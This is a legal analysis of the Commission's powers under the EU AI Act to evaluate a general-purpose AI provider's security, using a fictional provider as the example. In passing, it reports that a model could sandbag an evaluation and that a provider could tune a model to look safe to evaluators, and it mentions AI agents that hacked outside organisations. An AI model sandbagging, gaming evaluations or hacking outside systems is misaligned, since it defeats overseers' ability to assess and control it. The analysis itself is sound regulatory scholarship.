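Evaluating a model does not strictly have to include testing its security. The Commission could evaluate only the model's behaviour and find that it gives substantial help with biological weapons. It could then request better protection as a mitigation measure, based on the concern raised by that evaluation and on documents showing that the provider stores the weights carelessly. Nobody would have tested the security, so this approach would miss providers whose documents look good but whose actual security is bad.

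The argument from effectiveness therefore supports some independent checking, but not an unlimited amount. A court could accept it for a configuration review of the weight store, which would show how many people can decrypt the weights, without accepting it for a simulated burglary.

### Theft of weights as a systemic risk

Article 92(1)(b) also lets the Commission evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, even if it does not suspect a breach. To use this provision for security testing, the Commission would have to connect the possible theft of the model's weights to a systemic risk.

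Theft of model weights fits the Act's definition of systemic risk imperfectly. Under Article 3(65), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Theft is not specific to them, since criminals also steal chip designs and customer databases. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the businesses that supply and build on models. Stolen weights could spread this way if the thief published them, but probably not if an intelligence service kept them secret.

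It is more natural to treat theft as a way for a systemic risk to arise. Suppose the fictional provider's model can help amateurs make a biological weapon, and the provider blocks this help with filters on its servers. The systemic risk is mass harm from the weapon. Theft makes that harm more likely because the thief can run the model without the filters. The Code of Practice takes the same approach. Its list of specified systemic risks does not include theft, while its security commitment concerns systemic risks that could arise from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access or theft.

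The distinction does not rule out security testing under point (b), because the size of a risk depends on how it can arise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 0.1% chance that someone causes a disaster through the provider's filtered service and a 5% chance that someone steals the model. If a thief would cause a disaster one time in ten, theft adds another 0.5%, and an investigation that ignored security would miss five-sixths of the total risk. The same point holds whenever a model's safety depends heavily on safeguards on the servers. Recital 110 also lists model security among the factors that influence systemic risks.

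The Commission cannot investigate a systemic risk properly without considering its causes. A provider could argue, though weakly, that Article 92(1)(b) lets the Commission investigate only the risks themselves because it does not mention sources, whereas Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess systemic risks "including their sources".

The more serious problem is that the opening words of Article 92(1) govern both points (a) and (b). An investigation of systemic risk under point (b) is still an evaluation "of the general-purpose AI model concerned", so relying on that point does not avoid the dispute about the word "model". It does give the Commission a better explanation of why security matters, which may help persuade a court to accept the middle reading.

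Point (b) also covers only part of the security duty. The Commission would need to explain what harm a thief could do with the particular model. That would be hard for a model no more capable than one anyone can download, because a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing it. Point (b) would not cover weaknesses that could only interrupt the service, unless the interruption could cause large-scale harm.

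### Models that the provider has not released

The fictional provider has probably trained a successor to the model it sells, and a thief would probably prefer the successor. According to Pistillo, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

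Two exclusions in the Act could put such a model outside the Commission's reach. Article 3(63) leaves pre-market research models out of its definition of a general-purpose AI model, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, treats the two provisions as reinforcing each other. If they apply, the security duty does not yet exist, so the Commission has no compliance to assess.

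Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin, lawyers have invoked the research exemption in this case, saying that it puts testing beyond the Act's reach. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open as early as December 2026.

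Releasing a model changes its legal position, possibly retroactively. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training, and that providers' obligations apply throughout the lifecycle. If someone copied the weights from a training cluster in March and the provider released the model in May, the Commission could argue from May onward that the provider should have protected the weights in March. If the provider cancelled the release after the theft, the exclusions might mean that it never had a duty to protect them.

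Under the Commission's view of the lifecycle, it also matters whether a successor counts as a new model. If the successor is the released model with further training, both versions come from the same pre-training run, and the Commission could argue that they are one model, which is already on the market. A successor trained from scratch would be a new model.

Many companies also use their unreleased models for everyday work, and the exclusions are much weaker there. Pistillo's main argument is that this use can place a model on the market. To be useful inside a company, a model usually needs software around it, such as a coding assistant, and this makes it part of an AI system. Under the Act, a provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider integrates it into its own system and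 puts that system into service. So if the fictional provider gives its engineers in Dublin a coding assistant that runs on the successor, the successor counts as being on the market and the security duty applies.

Recital 97 also contains an exception for purely internal use. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's guide, says the Act generally does not apply to a model used only internally, as long as the company could offer its products and services without the model and the use leaves individuals' rights untouched. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds a third condition, that the model is not a systemic-risk model. If the Commission is right, the exception cannot relieve a provider of the security duty under Article 55, because that duty applies only to systemic-risk models.

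The European Commission's later guidelines also count some use of a model for internal processes as placing it on the market, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it bases its enforcement on them.

Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that using a model in one's own business counts as placing it on the market. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Another EU law extends a similar phrase to cover use in a trader's own business. But this reading would leave almost no difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, and Pistillo finds the argument based on AI systems more persuasive.

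A provider might instead say that its in-house model is a research tool. Article 2(6) exempts a model or system only if the provider built it and put it into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction, defining scientific research as work in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. A model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour would probably qualify, but one that helps engineers build the next commercial product probably would not. Pistillo concedes that the distinction is blurry, because the same discovery can be good science and improve a product.

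Another reason to read the Act as covering in-house general-purpose models is that excluding them would leave out the most capable models while still covering in-house systems built on weaker ones. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house, and notes that an internal-only OpenAI model had the broadest confirmed role in one of the 2026 break-ins.

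The case for covering in-house models is fairly strong when staff in the EU use them, but weaker when only staff elsewhere do. The Act refers to own use "in the Union", and Pistillo considers it unclear how courts will interpret those words. If only engineers in California use the successor, the fictional provider can argue that it has not put any system into service in the EU. It is even harder to argue that the Commission can evaluate a model still in training, which nobody uses for ordinary work. Stan reported in August 2026 that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 has no explicit provision for this, and for a model still in development the claim conflicts with the exclusion in Article 3(63).

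The exclusions matter most when a provider stores its unreleased models separately from its released ones. If a released model and its unreleased successor are in the same weight store, a configuration review for the released model will also show who can copy the successor. If the successor is on a separate research cluster, the evaluators would need to show that the Act already applies to it.

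## What access the Commission can demand under the 2026 implementing regulation

Article 2 of the implementing regulation expands on the single sentence about access in Article 92(3) of the AI Act. It lists APIs, internal access, source code, model weights, hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and modify the system state, and every level of access that the provider gives its employees.

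The Commission must adopt an access decision before a provider has to provide any of this. The decision must specify the means, tools, components and conditions of access and set a time limit. The Commission can ask for only some of the listed items in a given evaluation. It can also ask for something that isn't listed, because the words "may include" introduce the list.

### What each type of access offers

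The access decision may set minimum standards for an API's performance, latency (the delay before an answer) and throughput (how many requests the connection can handle), which could prevent a provider from complying with a connection limited to ten prompts a day. An API suits tests of dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks but is of little use in a security review.

Article 2 does not define "internal access", which probably means using the model from inside the company's network, with the tools that staff use, and perhaps in versions that customers never see. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked for an explicit right to test versions of models from before the provider adds safety measures. Uuk was writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.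 The final text does not mention such versions, so the Commission would have to treat them as part of internal access or rely on the open-ended list. Internal access would be useful in a security review because some weaknesses are visible only from inside the company, such as an internal tool that lets any engineer download a model file.

Article 92(3) of the Act names source code, so the Commission could demand it without the implementing regulation. BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Commission to remove source code from the regulation's list, arguing that access to it adds little to an evaluation and could expose proprietary information to competitors. Removing it would have changed little, because the Commission could still have relied on Article 92(3).

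The item on model weights is more contentious. BSA argued that compelled access contradicts regulators' expectation that providers guard their weights closely, and that countries with weaker security or hostile interests could cite it as a precedent. It also pointed out that the Code of Practice does not oblige signatories to give evaluators the weights. Uuk considered access to weights and infrastructure important because tests through an API can miss systemic risks. One example was METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without the evaluators noticing. But METR lacked access to the model's internal reasoning, so the example supports deeper access in general better than it supports access to weights.

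Both sides were thinking mainly about tests of a model's behaviour. Evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights to check how a provider guards them. They need to know where the files are, which accounts can read them and whether copying one sets off an alert. They can test the alert with a dummy file. Article 2 also refers to "access to" the weights and does not mention handing over a copy, so evaluators could use the provider's own machines for any work that requires the real files.

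"System state" is also undefined, but it probably means the information that a model and its software hold while they run, such as the instructions loaded before a conversation or the numbers passing through the model's layers. Researchers can change these numbers to see what drives a model's behaviour. BSA wanted the Commission to delete the word "modify", arguing that Article 92 is "an evaluation power, not an intervention power". It feared that experts might alter a live model. The Commission kept the word but limited it to changes made "during interaction with the model". It would struggle to use this item to justify changing a server's firewall, let alone breaking through it.

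Employee-level access may be the most useful item for a security review, because evaluators with an ordinary engineer's account can see directly what that engineer can reach. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that the phrase sets "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", according to PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site. The standard does vary by provider. If 400 employees at one company can download the weights, the Commission can ask for the same ability, but a company that lets nobody read the decrypted weights has no such access to share. This does little harm in a security review, because evaluators want to find such differences. However, the item covers only access that the provider has "granted" to employees, so it does not cover exploiting a flaw to open forbidden files.

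### Limits on both sides

The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the provider can check this against the purpose the Commission states. For example, the Commission has good reason to demand a list of everyone who can open the key-management system if it is assessing compliance with the cybersecurity obligation in Article 55(1)(d), but no obvious reason to do so if it wants to know whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

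"Appropriate" is a weaker word than "necessary", because access can be appropriate even when something less intrusive would work equally well. But the difference probably matters less than the wording suggests, since Recital 1 of the implementing regulation mentions proportionality, which is also a general principle of EU law, and Article 2(4) refers only to elements of the model that are "necessary" for the evaluation. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, also pointed to Article 78(2) of the Act, which lets the AI Office request only data that is strictly necessary for exercising its powers. The fictional provider could use any of these provisions to argue that evaluators need only an export of its security settings, not a login.

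The provider must not impose "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation" when it gives access. For example, it could ask code reviewers to work on a supervised computer in its office, but it could not show them printed extracts and refuse to let them search the rest. The word "materially" allows ordinary precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login, which takes an evaluator a few seconds.

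The ban on constraints must be applied carefully in a security evaluation, because most security controls are constraints on access. Suppose the fictional provider's key-management system never lets anyone export a decryption key. Evaluators may need the system to decrypt the weights so they can run the model, but they do not need the key itself. If they want to test how safe the key is, they should leave the control in place, because it is what they are testing. The ban protects only an "appropriate evaluation", so the Commission could not sensibly use it to have a control removed and then criticise the provider for not having it.

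### From the March draft to the July text

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. PPC Land quoted much of the draft Article 2, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarised it. The main differences from the final text of 20 July are these:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of an access decision | Means, components and conditions of access | Also tools and a time limit |
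| Link between access and purpose | No necessity test, according to BSA | Access must be appropriate to the objectives |
| System state | Inspect and modify "system state interaction with the model" | Inspect and modify it "during interaction with the model" |
| Employee-level access | An item on the list | Kept, with the words "but is not limited to" |
| Logging of the Commission's access | "Disable and remove" | "Disable" only |
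| Timing | Timely and effective access | Access without undue delay and within the time limit |
| Source code, weights and hosting infrastructure | Listed | Still listed |

The main gain for providers was the link between access and purpose. AI & Partners had proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives", BSA had asked for something similar, and the regulation gives them a milder version. The ban on impeding constraints, which helps the Commission, is probably also new, since the two trade associations criticised the draft almost phrase by phrase and neither mentioned such a ban.

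The associations lost on most other points. BSA wanted the Commission to give up access to weights and to limit infrastructure access to what the provider owns or controls. It also wanted a compulsory structured dialogue before any access decision. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to access models only as a last resort, when documents and other information are insufficient, and preferably through APIs. None of these proposals is in Article 2. Elsewhere in the regulation, the Commission raised the minimum time for answering its preliminary findings, the provisional conclusions that come before a fine, from 14 days to 21, though CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks.

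### Infrastructure as a way in or a thing to examine

The implementing regulation does not say which kind of "access to the infrastructure" it means. The Commission might want to examine how a provider protects its servers, or it might need the servers only to reach the model.

The structure of Article 2 favours the view that infrastructure is a way of reaching the model. The article is titled "Access to general-purpose AI models", and the Commission requests access to a model under paragraph 1. Paragraph 2 lists what that access may include. Paragraph 4 obliges the provider to give the Commission access to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned" that are necessary for the purposes in Article 92(1). In ordinary language, the elements of a model do not include a server.

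The list's wording offers some support for the other view, because it refers to access *through* APIs but access *to* source code, weights and infrastructure. Evaluators clearly may examine source code and weights, so the shared preposition suggests they may examine infrastructure too. Paragraph 4 can also support the Commission, because it ties the necessary elements to the purposes in Article 92(1), which include checking compliance with the provider's obligations. One of those obligations is to protect the model, and the access would be useless for checking it if none of the elements could show how well the provider does so.

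On balance, infrastructure is more likely a means of reaching the model than something to be evaluated itself. The drafters could have written "elements of the model and its infrastructure" in paragraph 4 and did not. But this reading still allows a good deal of security checking. To reach the weights, evaluators have to go through the storage system that holds them, the accounts that can open them and the software that decrypts them. If the access decision names Article 55(1)(d) as the obligation under review, evaluators can record what they find along the way, such as a contractor's account from 2024 that still works, because nothing in Article 2 requires them to disregard it.

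Under this reading, evaluators could not use this item to inspect infrastructure that provides no route to the model, such as the fictional provider's payroll system or the badge readers at its sales office. In practice, the result is much the same as under the middle reading of "model", where an evaluation covers the controls that directly guard the weights.

The words "used for hosting" also limit what the Commission can demand. A server that answers customers' queries clearly hosts the model, but a provider might deny that a backup archive or a research cluster hosts it, since neither serves customers. The Commission could reply that hosting a file includes storing it, and that a thief could steal the model from a backup just as well. Article 55 does not contain the word "hosting", so the security duty may cover machines that this item does not. BSA also noted that one model may run on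 several platforms at once, which makes it unclear what infrastructure access means. Some of those platforms may belong to other companies, whose permission is a separate issue.

### Switching off the logs

Logs automatically record activity on a computer system, such as who logged in, which files they opened and what prompts they sent. Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require the provider to disable logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The draft also referred to removing logging measures, which might have meant uninstalling them.

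Uuk considered the power proportionate because it is meant to stop providers from watching an evaluation and adjusting the model to suit it. For example, a provider that could read the evaluators' prompts might train the model to refuse those questions while it still answered other dangerous ones. The results would then make the model look safer to the Commission than it was.

CCIA Europe objected that disabling logs conflicts with the security duty in Article 55(1)(d), because providers need logs to document access and monitor security. It added that providers might breach rules enforced by data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies or financial regulators. BSA was concerned that a provider without logs could not verify that evaluators had used their access only for the stated purpose.

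The security concern is well founded. If a thief stole an evaluator's password for the weight store, the fictional provider could not distinguish the thief from the evaluator without logs, and might never find out whether the weights had been taken. But the claim of a legal conflict is overstated. The Commission may disable logging only to the extent necessary, and an evaluation is usually recognisable from the content of its prompts. The provider can stop recording prompts while it continues to record logins, copied files and data leaving the network. The Commission would need a much better reason to switch off those records as well, and the AI Act's security duty would count against it.

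There is less reason to disable logs in a security evaluation. A provider that sees evaluators reading its list of accounts might still delete the embarrassing ones, so the Commission can copy the list at the start. Logs are also part of what evaluators check, because the Code of Practice expects signatories to have alerts for weights copied to unmanaged devices, and such alerts normally rely on a record of the copying.

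A test of whether the provider detects intrusions only works with logging on. If the Commission ordered the logs off and its testers went unnoticed, the result would not show how good the provider's defences are. The testers can keep the exercise secret by not telling the defenders who they are, while the system logs their activity like anyone else's.

As alternatives to disabling logs, BSA proposed a logging protocol agreed between the Commission and the provider, and CCIA Europe proposed controlled evaluation environments that keep logging in place. Under one possible protocol, a third party would hold the encrypted record of the evaluators' prompts until the evaluation was over. The provider could not adapt its model to those prompts in the meantime, and investigators would still have evidence if something went wrong.

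### Whether the list goes beyond the Act

The trade associations' most basic objection is that the Commission has given itself powers that the Act did not give it. BSA accepts that Article 92(3) is "deliberately open-ended" but argues that the provision is tied to evaluating a model, and that the list goes considerably further. CCIA Europe described the access in the draft as "unlimited". Uuk thought the same list clarified the Act's phrase "technical means and tools", which would improve legal certainty and make long court battles over access less likely.

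The access the Commission can demand depends on what kind of rule it was allowed to make. *Delegation of Rulemaking Powers to the European Commission Post-Lisbon* explains the two kinds in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Delegated acts, under Article 290, can supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. Implementing acts, under Article 291, set uniform conditions for applying a law. Article 92(6) of the AI Act provides for implementing acts, so the Commission could set uniform conditions for applying the Act but could not supplement or amend it. A committee of member-state representatives gave a favourable opinion on the regulation, but that opinion cannot expand the Commission's power.

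The Court of Justice's judgment in *Parliament v Commission* (2014), case C-65/13, sets the limits of an implementing act. The Commission may use one only to "provide further detail" on the parent law. The act must comply with that law's essential general aims, be necessary or appropriate for implementing it, and not supplement or amend it, even in non-essential respects.

The Court applied this strict formula generously in a case about EURES, a network of employment services that helps people find work in other member states. The parent law required national services to cooperate with one another and with the Commission but did not set up the network. The Commission did so by implementing decision, and the European Parliament challenged six parts of that decision. One part let private companies join, but Parliament read the parent law as referring only to public bodies. The Court rejected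 all six objections. On private companies, it reasoned that no provision of the parent law reserved the cooperation to public bodies, so admitting them merely added detail.

Most of the list in Article 2 would probably pass this test. It serves the aims of Article 92, since the Commission cannot evaluate a model without access to it. The weights are part of the model on any reading, and the Act names source code. Inspecting a model's state while it runs is a technical means of examining the model. Employee-level access is more open-ended, but the final text limits it to what suits the evaluation, so CCIA Europe's description of it as "unlimited" is no longer accurate.

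The logging power can rest on Article 92(6), although BSA said that it had no textual basis in Article 92. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to lay down "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations", and keeping an evaluation confidential easily counts as such a condition. The power looks weaker under Article 92(3) alone, which concerns access and not the provider's own records. The Court of Justice requires that implementing measures not be contrary to the parent law. A court could respect both that rule and Article 92(6) by reading the power narrowly, so that the Commission could not order a provider to switch off the logs it needs to protect the weights.

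Hosting infrastructure is the hardest item to defend, and its validity depends on what it means. If the item treats infrastructure as a way of reaching the model, it describes one of the "further appropriate technical means" and adds only detail. If it treats infrastructure as a separate thing to examine, it is valid only if Article 92 already allows such an examination. If a court decided that "the general-purpose AI model concerned" excludes everything around the model, a right to inspect servers for their own sake would supplement the Act.

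The Commission could cite the EURES case and argue that nothing in Article 92 limits evaluations to the model's behaviour. But the EURES decision organised cooperation between employment services, whereas Article 2 obliges companies to open their most sensitive systems and exposes them to fines if they refuse. A court might well want clearer support in the parent law before accepting such an additional burden as a detail of implementation. The Act's silence also looks more deliberate than the silence about private companies in the EURES case, because Article 55 mentions physical infrastructure and Article 92 does not.

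A court could protect providers without striking the item out, by upholding it on the narrower reading and judging each access decision separately. The Court of Justice did something similar when it allowed the Commission to plan the charter announced in the EURES decision but left the lawfulness of the charter's contents to any later case. Uuk is therefore right that the list clarifies the Commission's powers, but the list makes a dispute over security testing less likely only where the Act already gives reasonable support for the access.

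### The first four requests to the fictional provider

The Commission can demand the reports of past security tests with a request for information under Article 91, so it does not need Article 2 to get them. The reports describe the provider's security and give no access to the model.

The configuration review is well supported where it concerns the weights. The fictional provider could give evaluators read-only accounts for the weight store, which would be a modest form of infrastructure access. If it preferred to export the settings, the Commission should usually accept that, unless the export left out something important, such as the accounts of outside contractors. The request would be doubtful if it covered the whole office network's settings. The interviews also need a different basis, since Article 2 does not oblige engineers to answer questions in person. The Commission could send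 written questions under Article 91 or ask for a meeting that the provider is free to decline.

Whether the Commission can demand source code depends on what the code does. It can clearly demand the code that loads the weights and serves the model, because evaluators need it to understand how the model runs. It has a weaker claim to the key-management code, which does not affect the model's answers. But that code controls when the weights become readable, so the Commission can argue that it is part of the means of access to an element of the model. This argument would probably succeed if the access decision named the security duty as its purpose. The provider cannot hand over code that only the data centre's owner has.

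The vulnerability scan of a copy is the least certain of these requests, even though it is safer than scanning the live system. Because the copy contains no real weights and serves no customers, it is not infrastructure "used for hosting" the model, and scanning it would not give evaluators access to any element of the model. The Commission could argue that the list is open-ended and that an access decision may specify "tools", but those tools are meant to provide access to the model. Article 2 also does not expressly oblige a provider to build anything new for an evaluation.

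The Commission has a stronger legal basis for scanning the live servers that hold the weights than for requiring the provider to build a copy to scan, although it would still have to show that running a scanner counts as access. It could propose a scan of the live servers and offer to accept a scan of a faithful copy instead. A provider worried about crashes would then have a strong incentive to build the copy voluntarily.

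## Whether a penetration test needs its own legal basis and whose permission it needs

The last two requests to the fictional provider are a penetration test of its live system and an unannounced red-team exercise. Article 92 fits both badly because it obliges a provider to give access, whereas a penetration tester tries to get access that the provider has not given. A tester who is handed a password for the weight store learns nothing about whether a thief could have got in without one.

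Companies that hire penetration testers avoid this puzzle by keeping their security measures in place and giving the testers permission to try to break in. The fictional provider could give the Commission the same permission, but it is much less clear that the Commission could order the provider to grant it.

### Ordering a provider to permit an attack

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, an access decision must specify the "conditions" of access, and the Commission might try to use that word to require a penetration test. For example, it could demand an ordinary engineer's account and require the provider, as a condition, to let evaluators try to reach the decryption keys from there. Security firms often start a test this way, assuming that an attacker has already stolen one employee's login.

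However, these are conditions for providing access to the model. They can settle when evaluators log in, from where and with which account, but requiring the provider to let evaluators defeat its controls would be a separate obligation. The Commission can also demand access to the weights directly, so a penetration test would not give it any access to the model that it could not have ordered. It would only learn how well the provider's controls work. A penetration test is therefore more a method of evaluation than a means of access, and its best legal basis is Article 92(1), which allows evaluations of compliance without listing any methods.

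Article 92(1) gives the Commission a power but places no duty on the provider. Paragraph 5 requires the provider to supply the information and access requested, but no paragraph requires it to allow an attack. A provider that handed over accounts, code and settings but refused to let evaluators exploit flaws could argue that it had complied with the article.

Some probing falls short of an attack. For example, an evaluator with an engineer's account can try to open the folder that holds the weights. If it opens because someone set the permissions wrongly, the evaluator has found a serious weakness without defeating any control. An access decision could probably cover this test, which is little more than a practical check on the configuration review. But if the system refuses access and the evaluator uses a software flaw to get in, the evaluator is carrying out a penetration test.

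### How other EU laws provide for security tests

Providers can cite EU laws that expressly mention such tests. One is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. A user's question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, quotes DORA's Article 25, which lists penetration testing alongside vulnerability scans, source code reviews and physical security reviews. This list covers most of what the Commission wants from the fictional provider.

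Article 26 of DORA goes further and requires threat-led penetration tests, which imitate the methods of real attackers. The *DORA* page of the FMA, Austria's financial regulator, says only selected firms have to carry them out. Those firms must test live systems that support their critical or important functions at least every three years, according to the text in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. The supervisor can ask for more or fewer tests, depending on the firm's risks.

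Article 27 of DORA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 27 DORA*, also requires testers to be "of the highest suitability and reputability" and to have specific expertise in penetration testing and red-teaming. A further European Commission regulation sets out the procedure, which mirrors TIBER-EU, a framework European central banks developed for attacking financial firms safely.

Article 32 of the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law for important sectors, lets national authorities subject "essential entities" to on-site inspections, security audits and "security scans", the scans "where necessary with the cooperation of the entity concerned". Even non-intrusive scanning of publicly accessible systems has its own provision, Article 11, which allows national incident response teams to do it as long as it does not disrupt any service.

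Both laws date from December 2022, 18 months before the AI Act. The legislature therefore had two examples of how to provide for security testing when it wrote Article 92, and it followed neither. A provider can argue that it left security testing out deliberately.

The argument is good but not conclusive. DORA and NIS2 deal with digital security throughout, while the AI Act covers the cybersecurity of general-purpose models in one point of one article, so its lack of detail is less surprising. NIS2 also sets only a minimum list of supervisory measures (recital 122, as published by Hannes Snellman). The list does not mention penetration tests, and a member state could add them. But it would do so through its own legislation, and the Commission cannot legislate for itself in an access decision.

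DORA is a further problem for the Commission, because under it the bank arranges the test of its own systems and the supervisor only oversees it. If Article 92 allowed evaluators to attack an unwilling provider's systems, the Commission would have an implied power more intrusive than the one DORA expressly gives financial supervisors. A court would probably need persuading that the legislature intended this.

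### How clearly the law must authorise a test

Several rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, protect businesses as well as individuals. Article 52(1) requires any limitation of these rights to be "provided for by law" and proportionate.

The Court of Justice had already developed a similar rule in *Hoechst* (case 46/87, 1989). Hoechst, a German chemical company, had refused to let Commission inspectors into its offices during a cartel investigation. The Court held that any intervention by public authorities in the private activities of a person or company "must have a legal basis" and that EU law protects against "arbitrary or disproportionate intervention" (text as published by CVCE).

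Hoechst nevertheless lost. The law at the time let inspectors enter premises and examine business records but did not mention searching for them. The Court reasoned that a right of entry would be of little use if inspectors could only ask for documents they already knew about, so the right included searching for unknown ones. This reasoning helps the Commission because it shows that a general power can include methods the law doesn't list.

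Supporters of penetration tests can argue in the same way that a power to check security is of little use if evaluators see only what the provider shows them. But the comparison is not very close, because evaluators who can read settings, code and access lists learn a good deal that the provider may not know. Article 92 therefore keeps much of its value without a simulated attack.

*Hoechst* also held that inspectors relying on the company's cooperation could ask to see inside any cupboard, but could not force it open or search without the management's permission. If the company resisted, they needed help from the national authorities, which applied their own legal safeguards. A penetration test against the provider's will is much like forcing the cupboard open, but Article 92 has no procedure for bringing in national authorities.

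In *Roquette Frères SA v Directeur général de la concurrence* (2002), the European Court of Justice interpreted *Hoechst* in a case where the Commission wanted French authorities to help it inspect a company. The Court accepted that a national judge could check whether the coercive measures were arbitrary or excessive. No judge would carry out that check before a penetration test ordered under Article 92. The provider could challenge the order only in the EU courts, possibly after the test had crashed its service.

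The Court has not always demanded detailed wording. In *Schrems II*, a 2020 judgment on surveillance, it held that a law allowing interference with fundamental rights must itself define the scope of the interference. In a 2022 judgment on copyright filters, it accepted that a law may use open terms so that it can adapt to changing circumstances. The phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" in Article 92(3) is similarly open, and probably clear enough for read-only accounts and software that displays settings.

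Article 92 is probably not clear enough to authorise a forced break-in. Such a test can interrupt the service, expose customers' data and affect other companies, so one would expect the law to state who may carry it out, within what limits and who pays for any damage. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation does. The Commission could not fix this by writing careful limits into an individual access decision, because the decision would still need a law that allows the attack.

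The case law on intervention mainly concerns compulsion. If the fictional provider freely agrees to a penetration test, there is little interference to justify, and the Commission's general power to evaluate is probably a sufficient basis for it to take part. The agreement is free only if the Commission does not threaten a fine for refusing.

### Permission under criminal law

The testers also need protection from prosecution. *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally access an information system "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. A successful penetration tester meets every element of this offence except acting "without right".

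Access is "without right" if neither the owner nor "another right holder of the system or of part of it" has authorised it, or if national law does not permit it. The drafting is awkward because, read literally, it means testers would need both that authorisation and the permission of national law. This makes no difference in an ordinary commercial test, since national law permits people to attack their own systems or let others do so.

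Recital 17 of the directive adds that "mandated testing" without criminal intent does not lead to liability, for example when a company assigns someone to test its security. The Commission might argue that its evaluators also have a mandate, but the mandate in the recital's example comes from the company being tested. Evaluators who know that the provider has refused could hardly claim to believe they had its authorisation. They would have to argue that EU law permits the access anyway, and the legal basis for that in Article 92 is doubtful.

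The risk would fall mostly on outside experts. EU officials have immunity in the member states for their official acts. The directive also excludes public bodies exercising state authority and public international organisations from its definition of "legal person", so its corporate liability rules do not apply to them. A private security firm working for the Commission could not rely on that exclusion, and its employees are not EU officials.

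US law also matters because the fictional provider's servers are in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by US federal, state and local law enforcement agencies and by US intelligence agencies, but not work by the European Commission. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind courts, and a company that suffers losses can still sue.

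The provider's written authorisation removes most of this risk for the systems it controls. It would probably do so even if the Commission had ordered the provider to sign, because neither law requires the owner to want the test. If the provider refuses to sign, the Commission can at most fine it, and only if the order was lawful. A fine does not authorise access to the provider's systems, so the evaluators still could not start.

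The authorisation also has to be precise, because testers who go beyond its terms may lose their protection. It should list the systems, dates and permitted methods, and name someone who can stop the test. Parties that consented to a test can still dispute what the testers did, as Anthropic and Cathedral have.

### Rented servers and models hosted by others

A provider can authorise an attack only on what it controls. BSA told the Commission that providers routinely offer their models through other companies' cloud platforms, model repositories and API gateways, and may lack the "contractual or legal authority" to open that infrastructure to evaluators.

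The directive refers to "part of" a system, so different parties have to authorise attacks on different parts. The fictional provider can authorise an attack on its own accounts, software and rented virtual machines, but the data centre's owner has to authorise an attack on the physical machines, the building and the software that keeps customers' systems separate.

The large cloud companies generally let customers test their own rented resources without asking first. Their rules typically forbid trying to overload the service, reach other customers' data or break into the underlying platform. So the fictional provider could probably agree to a test that starts from an engineer's stolen login. But it would need the cloud company's permission to test whether an attacker who rents a neighbouring machine can read the weights from memory. Without that permission, the test would leave out a route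 that a capable thief might well try.

BSA asked for a separate mechanism that would let the Commission deal directly with the hosting company when it really needed access to third-party infrastructure. The implementing regulation does not create one. The duties in Article 92 apply to the provider and its representative, so the Commission cannot use an access decision to order a cloud company to accept a penetration test unless that company is also the model's provider.

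DORA solves the same problem through contracts. Where a technology supplier supports a bank's critical or important functions, Article 30 requires their contract to oblige the supplier to "participate and fully cooperate" in the bank's threat-led penetration tests (EUR-Lex). The contract must also give the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. If a test would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients, the parties can agree on another way of providing assurance.

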